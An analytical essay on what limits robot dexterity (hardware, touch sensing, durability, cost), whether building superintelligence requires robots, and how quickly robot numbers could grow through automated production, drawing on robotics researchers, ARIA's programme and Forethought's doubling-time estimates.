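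A video of someone using a screwdriver shows where the fingers go but gives little idea of how hard they press. If dexterity depends on that information, more videos won't supply it. Brooks also suspects that developers are wrong to train robots to turn each sensor reading directly into a movement. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, concluded that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

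A common reply is that robots don't need human senses. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, mentions the comparison with driverless cars. Their cameras can't do everything a human eye does, but radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, help make up for this. A robot hand might likewise combine simple pressure sensors with infrared or other signals.

The comparison helps less than it seems to, because developers can put lidar on a car and record as much driving as they like, so the training data includes lidar readings. Putting an infrared sensor on a robot's finger adds nothing to videos of people who weren't wearing one. The reply therefore works for data from robots or from people wearing suitable gloves, and Brooks accepts it in those cases. When a reader suggested other sensors, he answered that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras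 alone, as Tesla and Figure had promised to do.

### What cameras can do

Results with ordinary cameras are a more serious challenge to Brooks. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors, yet they used a key and spread peanut butter, two tasks that Holson had thought would require such sensors. Holson told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist lets the robot "see forces by seeing how everything smushes". The camera shows the robot's rubber fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the robot estimates the force from that.

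This shows that vision can replace touch more often than Brooks expected, but it isn't a direct test of his claim about videos of people. Physical Intelligence trained its robots on teleoperated demonstrations, so the wrist cameras recorded the same rubber fingers that the robot would later use. Figure's Helix 2.5 is closer to a direct test, because its general training used recordings of human behaviour. According to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), Figure regards the model as the first proof that a robot can learn whole-body skills from human experience and use them in new places. But it still needed robot data for each chore, and the chores required little sense of touch. Holson has pointed out that folding towels requires no feeling in the fingers and can be done with a precision of only one to three centimetres.

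The robots' slowness also hides part of the problem. Most robot models specify positions, such as where the hand should be next, rather than forces. A simple model of an arm treats it as a spring that pulls the hand towards its target:

F = k(x_target − x)

F is the force, k is the stiffness, and the term in brackets is the distance between the hand and its target. Suppose the model puts the target one centimetre inside an egg. An arm with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre would press with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag of rice. At a stiffness of 100, it would press with one newton, and the egg would probably survive.

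Engineers have known for more than 40 years how to make a robot arm soft in one direction and stiff in another, so that it can write on a whiteboard without crushing the pen. But this has usually required detailed knowledge of the task. A robot can instead move slowly and correct its position before the force builds up. The MIT roboticist Pulkit Agrawal compares this to moving a chair with a car, which is possible if the driver goes slowly enough.

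Carolina Parada, the head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that her team was surprised by how far robots could get without senses other than vision. But Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, thinks no useful autonomous humanoid will rely on position control alone. Cameras also help little once the object is out of sight. Walker's examples are finding a key in a pocket and unscrewing a medicine bottle, where the hand covers the parts a camera would need to see.

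Brooks therefore looks wrong about slow work in plain view, where robots guided by cameras have already done much of what he thought required touch. He is probably right about work that is fast and delicate, or that people do by feel.

### Durability and cost

A dexterous robot can still be useless if it keeps breaking. 时代周报 cites a report by the Chinese outlet 晚点 that the hands on Tesla's robots lasted only six weeks while the robots were training to sort parcels. Each hand cost more than $6,000, and replacement parts for one working robot came to nearly $100,000 a year. The hands seem to account for nearly all of that, since replacing both every six weeks would cost about $104,000 a year.

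If such a robot worked 20 hours every day, the parts would cost about $14 an hour, not counting the price of the robot itself. If it were three times slower than a person, they would cost about $41 for each hour of human work it replaced. Halving the price of the hands would roughly halve that cost. Making the hands last two years would save much more, cutting their cost to about $6,000 a year.

Tesla has not solved the problem yet. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that the company had increased production of Optimus about tenfold in recent months but was struggling to make the robots reliably, partly because of their intricate hands. At a shareholder meeting in December 2026, Musk pointed out that robots can't repair themselves. Human skin, by contrast, grows back as it wears away.

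Some hardware faults appear only after long use, so a short demonstration won't reveal them. Agility found that a few of its robots fell over when they crouched, then worked perfectly once they stood up. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing over thousands of steps, until crouching was enough to disconnect a cable. Better control would not have fixed that connection.

Brooks and Julian disagree about how much cheaper robots can get. Brooks argues that machines which move real loads can't shrink as computer chips did. He guesses that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so the price might fall by a factor of four (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Julian is more optimistic because many parts have already become much cheaper. Camera sensors, for example, used to cost hundreds of dollars and now cost $2 to $5. Hands remain expensive. 박 cites a forecast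 by the market researcher TrendForce that they will eventually make up 20–30% of a humanoid's hardware cost. In a robot that costs $20,000 to build, the pair would cost $4,000 to $6,000, which is less than Tesla reportedly paid for one hand.

Even a fourfold drop in robot prices may not change much. Understanding AI reports that a robot's price has historically been well under half the cost of putting it to work, with the rest going to expenses such as installation and programming. If the robot is 40% of the total, cutting its price by three quarters saves only 30%. Better software could save more by reducing the setup for each new job.

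Timothy Lee gives Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements, as an example of how this can hold robots back. The robots seemed to work very well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins are to blame, since as far as he knows the hardware required no breakthrough.

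### What ARIA is funding

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made one of the clearest bets on hardware. *Robot Dexterity* describes its £94 million programme, launched in 2024 on the premise that robot bodies have not kept up with AI. The programme was worth £57 million when ARIA chose its 26 projects, according to the University of Cambridge's *Three Cambridge robotics projects part of £57m ARIA programme*. The projects are a useful list of what experts think robots lack.

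Several are artificial skins. One team uses a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it. Another uses voltage changes in a continuous conducting sheet to locate pressure, which could avoid running a wire to every point. A group at University College London uses magnets in a flexible, stretchable skin to measure forces in three dimensions, according to The Next Web (2025).

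Other teams are trying to replace motors with something more like muscle. Inference Magazine describes soft pouches that change shape as fluid moves inside them, and a rubbery material that contracts when it receives a current. The rubbery material still needs a very high voltage, which its developers hope to reduce. Other projects aim to replace gearboxes with magnets that transmit motion, or to let several joints share one gearbox through clutches.

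At least half a dozen of ARIA's listed projects are about ways of designing or simulating hands rather than about new parts. This follows from the argument that the programme's director, Jenny Read, made in its founding document, *Robotic Dexterity* (2024). She explains that engineers usually build a body first and leave someone else to control it, whereas evolution developed bodies and nervous systems together. Some animal reflexes take 25 milliseconds, compared with about one millisecond for typical robot control. Animals manage with these slower reflexes because the mechanics of their bodies provide part of the control.

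ARIA has since received extra money to turn these components into complete systems that work outside the laboratory. This suggests that combining the parts is a problem in itself. But the programme was set up to fund hardware, so it would have found hardware problems even if software were a bigger obstacle.

### Hardware against software

Russ Tedrake, another MIT roboticist, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is exceptional and that people who blame it are making excuses. His evidence is that robots are very capable when a person controls them. Cotra also leans towards thinking that robots' brains are a bigger obstacle than their hardware.

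Read has a good objection to this use of teleoperation. The human brain is extremely good at working around bad equipment, so a person's success at a task doesn't show that the robot's hardware suits it. A robot with poor hardware may take much more computing power and data to control well than one with better hardware.

But Read and Tedrake can both be right. Teleoperation shows that a robot's body can do a task, while Read asks whether the body makes the task easy. Better control can make up for a cheap body, as when a wrist camera replaces a force sensor. A better body can also simplify control. For example, a soft fingertip moulds around an object, so the software doesn't have to place the fingertip perfectly. Since each can partly replace the other, the practical question is which improvement costs less.

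Companies can also change the objects robots handle. Brooks notes that soft shipping packages and suction grippers have developed together, making the packages easier for robots to pick up. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Cost matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Read's document lists the most important requirements for robots in 12 kinds of work, and cost comes first for six of them, including housework, warehouses and recycling. For laboratories, the requirements are speed, adaptability and robustness. A hand that is too expensive for folding laundry might therefore be worth buying for a laboratory, provided it doesn't break every six weeks.

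### Which jobs could today's bodies do?

Suppose someone wrote perfect control software tomorrow. Existing robots could then do some jobs immediately, while others would have to wait for better bodies.

| Job | Possible with today's bodies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys, folding towels, picking warehouse goods | Yes | Robots already do these at least some of the time |
| Using a key, making a sandwich | Yes, perhaps slowly | A robot without force sensors has done both |
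| Peeling an orange, turning a sleeve the right way out | Not with Physical Intelligence's gripper | It is the wrong shape |
| Opening any medicine bottle | Perhaps | The hand hides the lid, so touch matters |
| Finding a key in a pocket | Only with good touch sensors | Cameras can't see it |
| Carrying boxes for a whole shift | Yes on wheels, not with a cheap humanoid | The humanoid's motors overheat |
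| Lifting a person out of bed | Not safely on two legs | The robot could fall on them |
| A year of factory work with human-like hands | Not at a sensible cost | The hands wear out |

Software is therefore the main obstacle for simple tasks that a robot can do by sight, which include a lot of housework and probably a lot of routine laboratory work. Robots with ordinary grippers fail at these tasks about half the time, even though their hardware is capable of them. Hardware is at least as big a problem as software for tasks that rely on touch, require force from the fingertips, or must go on for months without repairs. A robot that could replace a mechanic or a nurse would need both better software and better hardware.

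In January 2026, Holson listed four medals still unclaimed from the first set of tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*: hanging the shirt, peeling the orange without a tool, using a key with only one hand, and going through a self-closing door that opens by pushing. The first three depend heavily on what the robot's hand can do. Holson now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15, and he considers reliability and safety the biggest remaining obstacles.

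### An experiment

A fair test of whether hardware or software holds robots back would have skilled teleoperators and an autonomous program use the same robot for the same tasks. If the operators succeeded in 95% of attempts and the program in 60%, software would account for at least 35 of the program's 40 failures per 100 attempts. The number could be higher, because operators usually can't feel what the robot touches.

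If both scored 60%, the fault could lie in the robot's body or in the equipment connecting the operator to it. A third group could settle this by doing the tasks while holding the robot's gripper, as people already do when they collect data with wearable pincers. If they did much better than the teleoperators, the gripper would be good enough and the missing sense of touch would be a more likely cause. Agrawal's group at MIT has built a glove that could help, with a robot hand attached about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the force on their joints.

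The last step would be to repeat everything with a better hand. If the program improved much more than the people did, Read would be right that a good body makes control easier. Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding comparison found no sign of a software gap, but it used only one kind of gripper and the operators were new to the task. A proper test would give operators time to practise and would run for months, long enough for a hand to wear out.

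## Does building superintelligence require robots?

If nobody can build superintelligence without robots, robots will come first, whatever the forecasts suggest. People who believe superintelligence requires robots may mean any of three things. One is that intelligence can develop only in something with a body. Another is that AI doesn't need a body but has to learn from the physical world, either through better data or through practice on real problems. The last is that AI depends on physical production because it runs on chips and electricity. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others. For example, AI needs power stations, but that doesn't show that it needs a body.

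### The case for a body

The classic argument that it does comes from Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who now doubts that video will make humanoids dexterous. Around 1990, most AI programs manipulated symbols. A typical one might have symbols for a monkey, a box and a banana, and work out how the monkey could reach the banana. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) objected that the programmer had already done the hard part by turning a messy room into symbols. His "physical grounding hypothesis" was that an intelligent system's representations must connect to the world through sensors and motors, not just typed input and output.

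Brooks's laboratory had a robot called Herbert that collected empty drinks cans from people's desks. One part of its program found a can and steered the robot to it, but sent no message to the part that controlled the arm. The arm began searching when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. Herbert needed no internal picture of the office because it could keep sensing its surroundings. The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh agreed that this approach could achieve a surprising amount, but argued in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991) that there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do.

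Brooks also made an evolutionary argument much like Moravec's. He inferred from humans' late arrival in the history of life that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and survive.

In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks gave two further reasons for building robots. Researchers who simulate a machine's senses can fool themselves about how well it would cope with reality. And without physical experience, he argued, a system's symbols mean nothing to it. The first is only a reason to test robots properly, but if the second is right, a superintelligence could not exist only in a data centre.

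Many researchers still hold a version of this view. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They point out that every agent generally agreed to be intelligent has one. Akshara Rai, a researcher at Meta, told Freethink that AI without a physical body "can never be truly intelligent" (*Does AI need a “body” to become truly intelligent?*).

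The fact that all agreed examples of intelligence have bodies is weak evidence that superintelligence needs one, because those examples are also all made of living cells. Evolution could produce intelligence only in creatures that fed themselves and avoided predators, but engineers don't have that constraint.

### What AI has done without one

Brooks accepted that evidence should decide whether his hypothesis was true, and there is now much more evidence. He recounts that in 1948 Alan Turing picked games and code-breaking as the best subjects for a thinking machine because they need little contact with the outside world. Turing thought that learning languages depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". He was right about games, but AI models have since learned languages from text. Brooks wrote in 2025 that these models produce far more human-like language than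 any earlier chatbot, according to *roboticist rodney brooks on generative ai hype*.

The AI systems that proved new theorems in 2026 had no bodies, yet they solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. This would be hard to explain if their symbols were meaningless to them in any way that mattered for reasoning.

Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, anticipated this better than Brooks did. Etzioni argued that an operating system or a database is also a real environment, where a program can act and see what happens, and that experiments there are much cheaper than with robots. His group was building a "softbot", or software robot, that worked in the UNIX operating system. Today's coding agents are much the same, but with a far more capable model.

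One good reply from defenders of the embodiment hypothesis is that language models learned from people who had bodies. Their training data includes, for example, thousands of accounts by people who have burned their hands. This second-hand experience may well be important, but if it is enough, AI can get it without robots.

The other reply is that such models aren't really intelligent. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* compares them to very sophisticated calculators for words, and Fellous and colleagues distinguish the "simulated" general intelligence that they may already have from actual general intelligence. This distinction might matter a great deal for whether an AI understands anything, but it matters less here, because superintelligence is a matter of performance, and a proof is no less correct when the AI that wrote it only simulates intelligence.

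### Abilities this evidence doesn't cover

AI's success in mathematics and programming, which are done in text, is weak evidence that AI without a body can picture how an unfamiliar machine will move or tell at a glance that a shelf is about to collapse. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research organisation for robot safety, write that models trained on text or even images lack spatial reasoning and intuitive physics.

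In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. (This is Shrikanth Narayanan, not Arvind Narayanan, the critic of Moravec's paradox.) They think it does require grounding, which means that something outside the system gives its symbols a consistent meaning, but that a digital environment can provide this. For example, an agent that runs a program and gets an error message has learned something about a world outside itself. They accept that physical intuition may require a body, but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition.

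That argument works for intelligence in general but may not hold for superintelligence, which has to exceed people in virtually all domains. Mechanical engineers and experimental physicists rely on physical intuition all the time. But an AI might get the same results by another method, such as calculating the load on a shelf instead of sensing that something looks wrong.

A more modest version of the embodiment hypothesis is that a body merely makes some abilities easier to learn. Alt and colleagues raise the possibility that training on physical tasks could suddenly improve AI's abilities, including on non-physical tasks. One could test this by training two similar models, replacing some of one model's data with robot experience, and comparing them on engineering and planning problems. Alt and colleagues say they would change their minds about embodiment if there were strong evidence that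 a model trained only on text can acquire physical skills and predict how the world behaves.

Even if AI needs a body, it may not need a robot. The definition that Fellous and colleagues use includes simulated bodies. Freethink reports that MIT's simulated cheetah robot got 100 days of running practice in three hours. But robot developers have found that simulated physics is imperfect.

### World models

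Yann LeCun thinks AI needs a different kind of training rather than a body. After leaving Meta in late 2025, he co-founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to develop world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He also proposes these predictive models for robots.

In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said such models would have to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data rather than large amounts of text. He called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. For example, people rarely write down what happens to a glass when someone pulls the tablecloth from under it, but a child who has tried it knows. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li is taking a similar approach with her company World Labs,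 which builds models of three-dimensional spaces. She calls the ability that language models lack "spatial intelligence".

LeCun is probably right that text alone is a poor way to learn about glasses and tablecloths, but the leading AI models no longer learn from text alone. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports him saying that language models are "completely useless" with signals such as industrial video. That goes too far. Many of the best robot models start from a language or image model, which suggests that those models have something to offer. LeCun's alternative is still unproven. Tech Times describes research from his circle in May 2026 that supported the training method but found that current world models are brittle.

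The best reply to LeCun and Li is that AI companies don't have to choose the right method in advance. If language-based models become excellent AI researchers, they could help invent better world models. LeCun would then be right that superintelligence needs world models, but wrong that language models are a dead end.

World models don't require general-purpose robots. Most of the data can come from cameras and scientific instruments. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a November 2026 survey, describes physical skill as something agents acquire by actively exploring rather than passively taking in data, so watching may not be enough. But people wearing cameras and sensors can record actions along with their results, and so can cars and today's clumsy robots. LeCun himself blames the lack of domestic robots on the limits of language models. If he is right, better AI has to come before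 domestic robots.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Tom Reed has a different reason for thinking that superintelligence can't develop entirely inside a data centre. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that getting good at most things takes practice on real problems. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. An AI improving itself in isolation would get better at its developers' tests, but not necessarily at anything else. Many forecasters, by contrast, expect AI that automates AI research to become superhuman at everything else soon afterwards.

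Reed has some evidence that this already happens. On SWE-bench, a coding test based on real software projects, the projects' human maintainers would by his account reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI, where one engineer may spend a week on an exercise to fix a single weakness.

Coding is still the easy case, because the internet is full of actual code. For most other work, such as closing investment deals or negotiating with armed groups, it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

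Reed argues that even if AI learns to get more out of less data, this can't help where there is no relevant data at all. Simulation won't help either, because an AI that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is accurate. Some facts don't exist until someone acts. For example, nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product until they can buy it. Reed connects this with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets reveal information no planner could collect in advance.

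The strongest objection is that AI could learn on the job, as people do. It wouldn't have to master diplomacy in the data centre if it could learn the skill in a few meetings. Reed doubts that isolated AI researchers could develop a method that learns this well, because they would need a wide range of real problems to test it on, as evolution had. But people learn algebra and how to run a company, which weren't among evolution's problems. This suggests a learning method can work far outside the problems that shaped it. Developers could test one on unfamiliar games, or on historical records with the outcomes hidden.

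Reed's argument is convincing for fields where feedback is slow and success is hard to measure. It fits Epoch AI's finding that models with excellent test scores still fall short of Epoch's employees. The argument is less convincing as a claim that every field will need long practice, since nobody knows how well future AI will learn from a few attempts.

It also gives robots a fairly small role. Reed describes giving AI more direct contact with the world as "Computer Use now, Robotics later". An AI can practise sales, law or management through a computer, and companies are already putting agents to work in offices. It would need robots, or people reporting back to it, only to practise physical work. So if Reed is right, superintelligence may take longer, but mostly because companies have to deploy software widely rather than wait for robots.

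### Chips and power

The claim that AI depends on physical production is the least controversial of the three. Training a model takes a data centre full of chips and a lot of electricity to run it. But people have built all of today's data centres without general-purpose robots, which do not exist.

People build data centres and make chips with specialised machines. Construction crews use cranes and excavators, and electricians connect the power and cooling. In a chip factory, one machine prints circuit patterns, others etch them or deposit thin layers of material, and automatic carriers move the silicon wafers between machines. Each machine does one job, and the building is designed around the equipment. Technicians install and repair it, often using know-how that nobody has written down.

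Robots could still increase the supply of computing power later. Alt and colleagues expect them to stop the cost and availability of workers from limiting what people can build. Capable robots would help a great deal if a shortage of electricians is delaying construction, but they wouldn't help if a finished building is waiting for chips or a grid connection.

Suppose that on-site labour makes up 15% of the cost of a data centre. Robots that did all of this work for free would cut the cost by only 15%. For larger savings, they would also have to work in the factories that make chips, transformers and turbines.

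The claim that building superintelligence requires robots would be stronger if superintelligence needed, say, a thousand times today's computing power. The world might not have enough workers to build that much quickly, so robots might have to come first. But AI is currently improving fast on the chips that people can make. An AI would need robots to keep its data centres running without people, but developers can build superintelligence long before it could survive alone.

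### Which claims would put robots first?

| Claim | Would robots have to come first? | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence needs a physical body | Yes, at least simple ones | Weak, given what AI has done without bodies |
| A body makes some abilities easier to learn | No, but they could speed things up | Plausible for physical intuition, untested for abstract reasoning |
| AI needs world models | No, cameras and existing machines can supply data | Fairly strong for physical tasks, unproven for the rest |
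| AI needs practice on real problems | Only for physical work | Strong where feedback is slow, uncertain elsewhere |
| AI needs chips and power | No, unless it needs far more than people can build | Certainly true, but people already make them |

Only the strict version of the embodiment hypothesis makes robots a precondition for superintelligence, and even that version doesn't require good ones. A baby learns about the world when it can barely hold a spoon, and robots with more capable bodies are already on sale. If one of these robots developed general intelligence by exploring its surroundings, it would probably become a general-purpose robot too, so the two technologies would arrive at about the same time.

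## How soon after superintelligence would capable robots follow?

If superintelligence arrives first, the world will probably have tens or hundreds of thousands of humanoids by then, most of them not very useful. Getting from there to millions of capable robots would take better control of existing bodies, better bodies, and enough factories to make them. Better control is mainly a software problem and could come within months. Better bodies need physical testing and factories take time to build, so both would probably take years. They can overlap, though, because a company can build factories for today's bodies while it designs the next ones.

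### Control

The quickest way to get useful robots would be for a superintelligent AI to operate them itself, as a human teleoperator does. A commenter on Inference Magazine's article argues that after an intelligence explosion, all robotics would be as easy as teleoperation. People learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so an AI that couldn't do at least as well wouldn't be superintelligent.

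Capable robots would follow if superintelligence includes motor skills, but AI can be extremely good at intellectual work without them. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which 12 language models controlled several robots, mostly in simulation. The robots included a humanoid and a robot dog from Unitree, and an arm fixed in a kitchen. Depending on the test, a model chose each movement itself, wrote a program to control the robot, trained a small neural network to do so, or supervised a controller that someone else had already trained.

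| Robot and task | What the language model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid getting up from the floor | Moved the joints, wrote a program or trained a controller | No model succeeded |
| Robot dog keeping its balance | Wrote a program | Nearly two seconds for the best models |
| Arm doing 40 kitchen tasks | Chose each movement of the hand | 0% to 5.5% success |
| Arm doing 10 of those tasks | The same, with a cursor that measured distances | 32% for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 6% |
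| Robot dog doing 11 navigation tasks | Steered a trained walking controller | 54 out of 100 for Mythos Preview |

Across all the tests except navigation, Mythos Preview had the highest combined score, 0.389, compared with 0.115 for the much older Claude Opus 4. The models often lost track of their position, and all of them did better when told which way the robot dog was facing. In a trial with a real robot dog, no model could steer it through one lap of the office corridors. One model detected a small bin but misjudged it as safely off to the left and steered the dog into it. The dog dragged the bin for a couple of metres before someone stopped it.

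The models controlled the arm much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a robot foundation model that proposed each movement. But on familiar tasks, MolmoAct did even better alone. Mythos Preview overrode it too often, including when its proposals would have worked. Supervision helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do alone, and Mythos Preview was the only model to complete a significant share of them.

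Large language models' failures at moving a robot's joints matter less than they seem to, because a superintelligence would more likely build a small, fast controller for that job. Language models are too slow to do it themselves. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so Berman and colleagues had to pause the simulation to wait for each command. The models that tried to build a controller had four hours, one graphics processor and a limit of 200,000 parameters, whereas Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has about five billion. Their failure to get the humanoid on its feet is therefore weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do with a whole data centre.

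Building robot controllers is a branch of AI research, so a superintelligence should be good at it. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects that once AI has taken over AI research, it will learn new skills, including operating robots, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Berman and colleagues found a small sign of this faster learning. Mythos Preview could plan a robot's route along an L-shaped corridor after one practice run, while the Opus models needed several. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 runs.

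Inference Magazine points out that progress in AI research may not carry over to robots. Developers can test a better language model on a computer, but a better robot controller needs trials on real robots, which are slow and expensive. This would slow a superintelligence down, but perhaps not by much. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 500,000 hours of experience in 25 days, about as much as Generalist had collected by April 2026. Much of it would show robots failing, so it would be less useful per hour than recordings of skilled people. Even so, a superintelligence that could get hold of a thousand existing robots would probably learn to control them well within months.

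### Design

Better control would be enough for simple jobs that robots can do by sight. Other jobs need stronger, more sensitive or longer-lasting hands, and a superintelligence would have to find out which of its designs worked.

Inference Magazine argues that many accounts of an intelligence explosion skip this step. An AI could, for example, propose a layout for the touch sensors in a robot's skin that accounts for wiring, flexibility and cost. But a simulation can't fully show how the skin would hold up to a month of intense use. New materials raise the same problem, because the models that predict their behaviour depend on experimental data. The article concludes that developers with very good AI would need fewer prototypes but would still need some, so progress would depend on how quickly they could make and test them.

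In another comment on the article, the blogger Dynomight gives a six-step sequence for what might happen:

1. Someone invents superintelligent AI.
2. Existing robots can't replace people at most tasks, however good the software, because there are too few robots and their hardware isn't good enough.
3. Better robots require a lot of research, and people have to do the physical part of it and build the factories.
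4. Research, robots, energy, factories and computer hardware each help to improve the others.
5. This loop gradually speeds up.
6. One day it can continue without people.

Dynomight expects a substantial delay between the first step and the last, because factories and power stations take people years to build. The second step is the most doubtful. Robots can already do a good deal under remote control, so better software could make many of them useful at once. A reader of Forethought's article on the industrial explosion compares this with Tesla's cars, which are already on the road and could all drive themselves if the AI were good enough. This comparison works better the more robots companies sell before superintelligence arrives.

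The third step is more convincing, but how long it takes depends on how many trials a superintelligence would need. Suppose engineers take a month to make a new robot hand and another month to test it, and need 12 versions to get a good one. That takes two years. An AI that learned four times as much from each version might need only three, which would take six months. It could also learn more from each round by ordering 50 different hands at once and testing them side by side.

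Neither method shortens the wear test. Testing whether a hand lasts two years takes two years of normal use, and if that means 20 hours a day, running the test around the clock saves little time. Engineers can speed up the test with heavier loads, but a tendon might then snap when a different part would have worn out first in normal use. If the hand were cheap enough, companies could start selling it after it had lasted three months in tests, and replace it when it broke. Design therefore seems likely to add a year or two for the harder jobs and very little for the easier ones.

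### How fast could robots build robots?

A few thousand good robots would be enough to change some laboratories, but not the whole economy. Forethought expects the first big gains in physical production to come from people working under AI direction. After that, automated factories could build robots and more automated factories. The key quantity would then be the robot doubling time, which is how long the robots and factories take to double in number.

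Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated it for Forethought in May 2025. They assumed today's physical technology, plus unlimited cheap AI that could control a robot as well as people control their bodies. Their first method compares the value of a factory's buildings and machines with what it produces in a year:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value each year could in principle pay for a copy of itself in one year. American manufacturing as a whole added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives about two years. (Forethought's article prints billions instead of trillions, and its summary table has the formula upside down, but neither slip affects the answer.)

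Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their estimate of the doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but fully automated factories could run day and night. They also expect superhuman management to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

The formula assumes that factories put everything they make into growth. Real factories mostly make things for people, such as cars, food and furniture, which is one reason the world's stock of machinery grows much more slowly than the formula implies. Manufacturers also depend on mines and power stations, whose capital isn't included in the $5.4 trillion. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* accounts for these suppliers by using the US government's tables of what every industry buys from every other. It finds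 that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, without any new technology or superintelligence. It is reassuring that the two methods give similar answers, although both assume that machines can do all the work.

Forethought's second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night could do three times as much work, and Davidson and Hadshar double this because, with AI directing it, the robot would work as well as the most productive people. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months.

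This is too fast because $100,000 covers only the use of existing factory space. Rapid growth would require new factories, and a factory that normally pays for itself over ten years would have to do so in one. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would also be extremely expensive. These problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making a robot. They trust this method less than the first.

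Their calculation leaves out wear. A simple way to include it is

T = 1 / (V/C − 1/L)

where T is the doubling time in years, V is the value of a robot's work per year, C is the cost of building one and L is how many years it lasts. V/C is the number of new robots that one robot can pay for each year, and 1/L is the share of robots that wear out. The table applies this to Forethought's numbers.

| Robot | Simple estimate | Allowing for new factories |
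|---|---|---|
| Costs $100,000 and lasts for many years | 5 months | About 1 year |
| Costs $200,000 and lasts for many years | 10 months | Up to 2 years |
| Costs $100,000 and lasts one year | Almost 9 months | Never doubles |
| Costs $200,000 and lasts one year | 5 years | Numbers fall |

For robots that last many years, doubling the price at most doubles the answer. A short life makes the price matter much more, and it can stop growth entirely. With a one-year doubling time, each robot pays for one new robot a year. If it also wears out after a year, it has only replaced itself. (New robots would start helping before the first doubling was complete, which would shorten the other times by about 30%.)

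Companies would replace worn parts instead of scrapping whole robots, but that can still be expensive. If a robot needed new $6,000 hands every six weeks, as Tesla's reportedly did, replacing them would use about 43% of the $240,000 and lengthen the simple estimate from five months to almost nine.

Speed matters even more. Forethought assumes robots twice as productive as an average person, but today's robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. A robot that took three times as long would have to work day and night to do what a person does in a working day. Its work would be worth $40,000 a year, and it would take two and a half years to pay for itself. An industrial explosion therefore depends on solving robot control first.

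Forethought's conclusion varies between "on the order of a year" and "on the order of a few years". The second is easier to defend, since the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years when demand was high.

### From thousands to millions

Even if the number of robots doubled every year, it would take many years to build a large stock from a small one. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Doubling yearly, a stock of 40,000 would take eight years to reach ten million.

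The starting number is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three other counts for the same six months, from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. But halving the starting number adds only one doubling, or one year.

Robots might also get cheaper as factories gain experience. Forethought expects, based on data from other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each and the last two three months each, so there would be ten million robots after five years instead of eight. But extending such trends far enough gives absurd results. The most aggressive version of Forethought's calculation ends with the number of robots doubling in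 less than a second.

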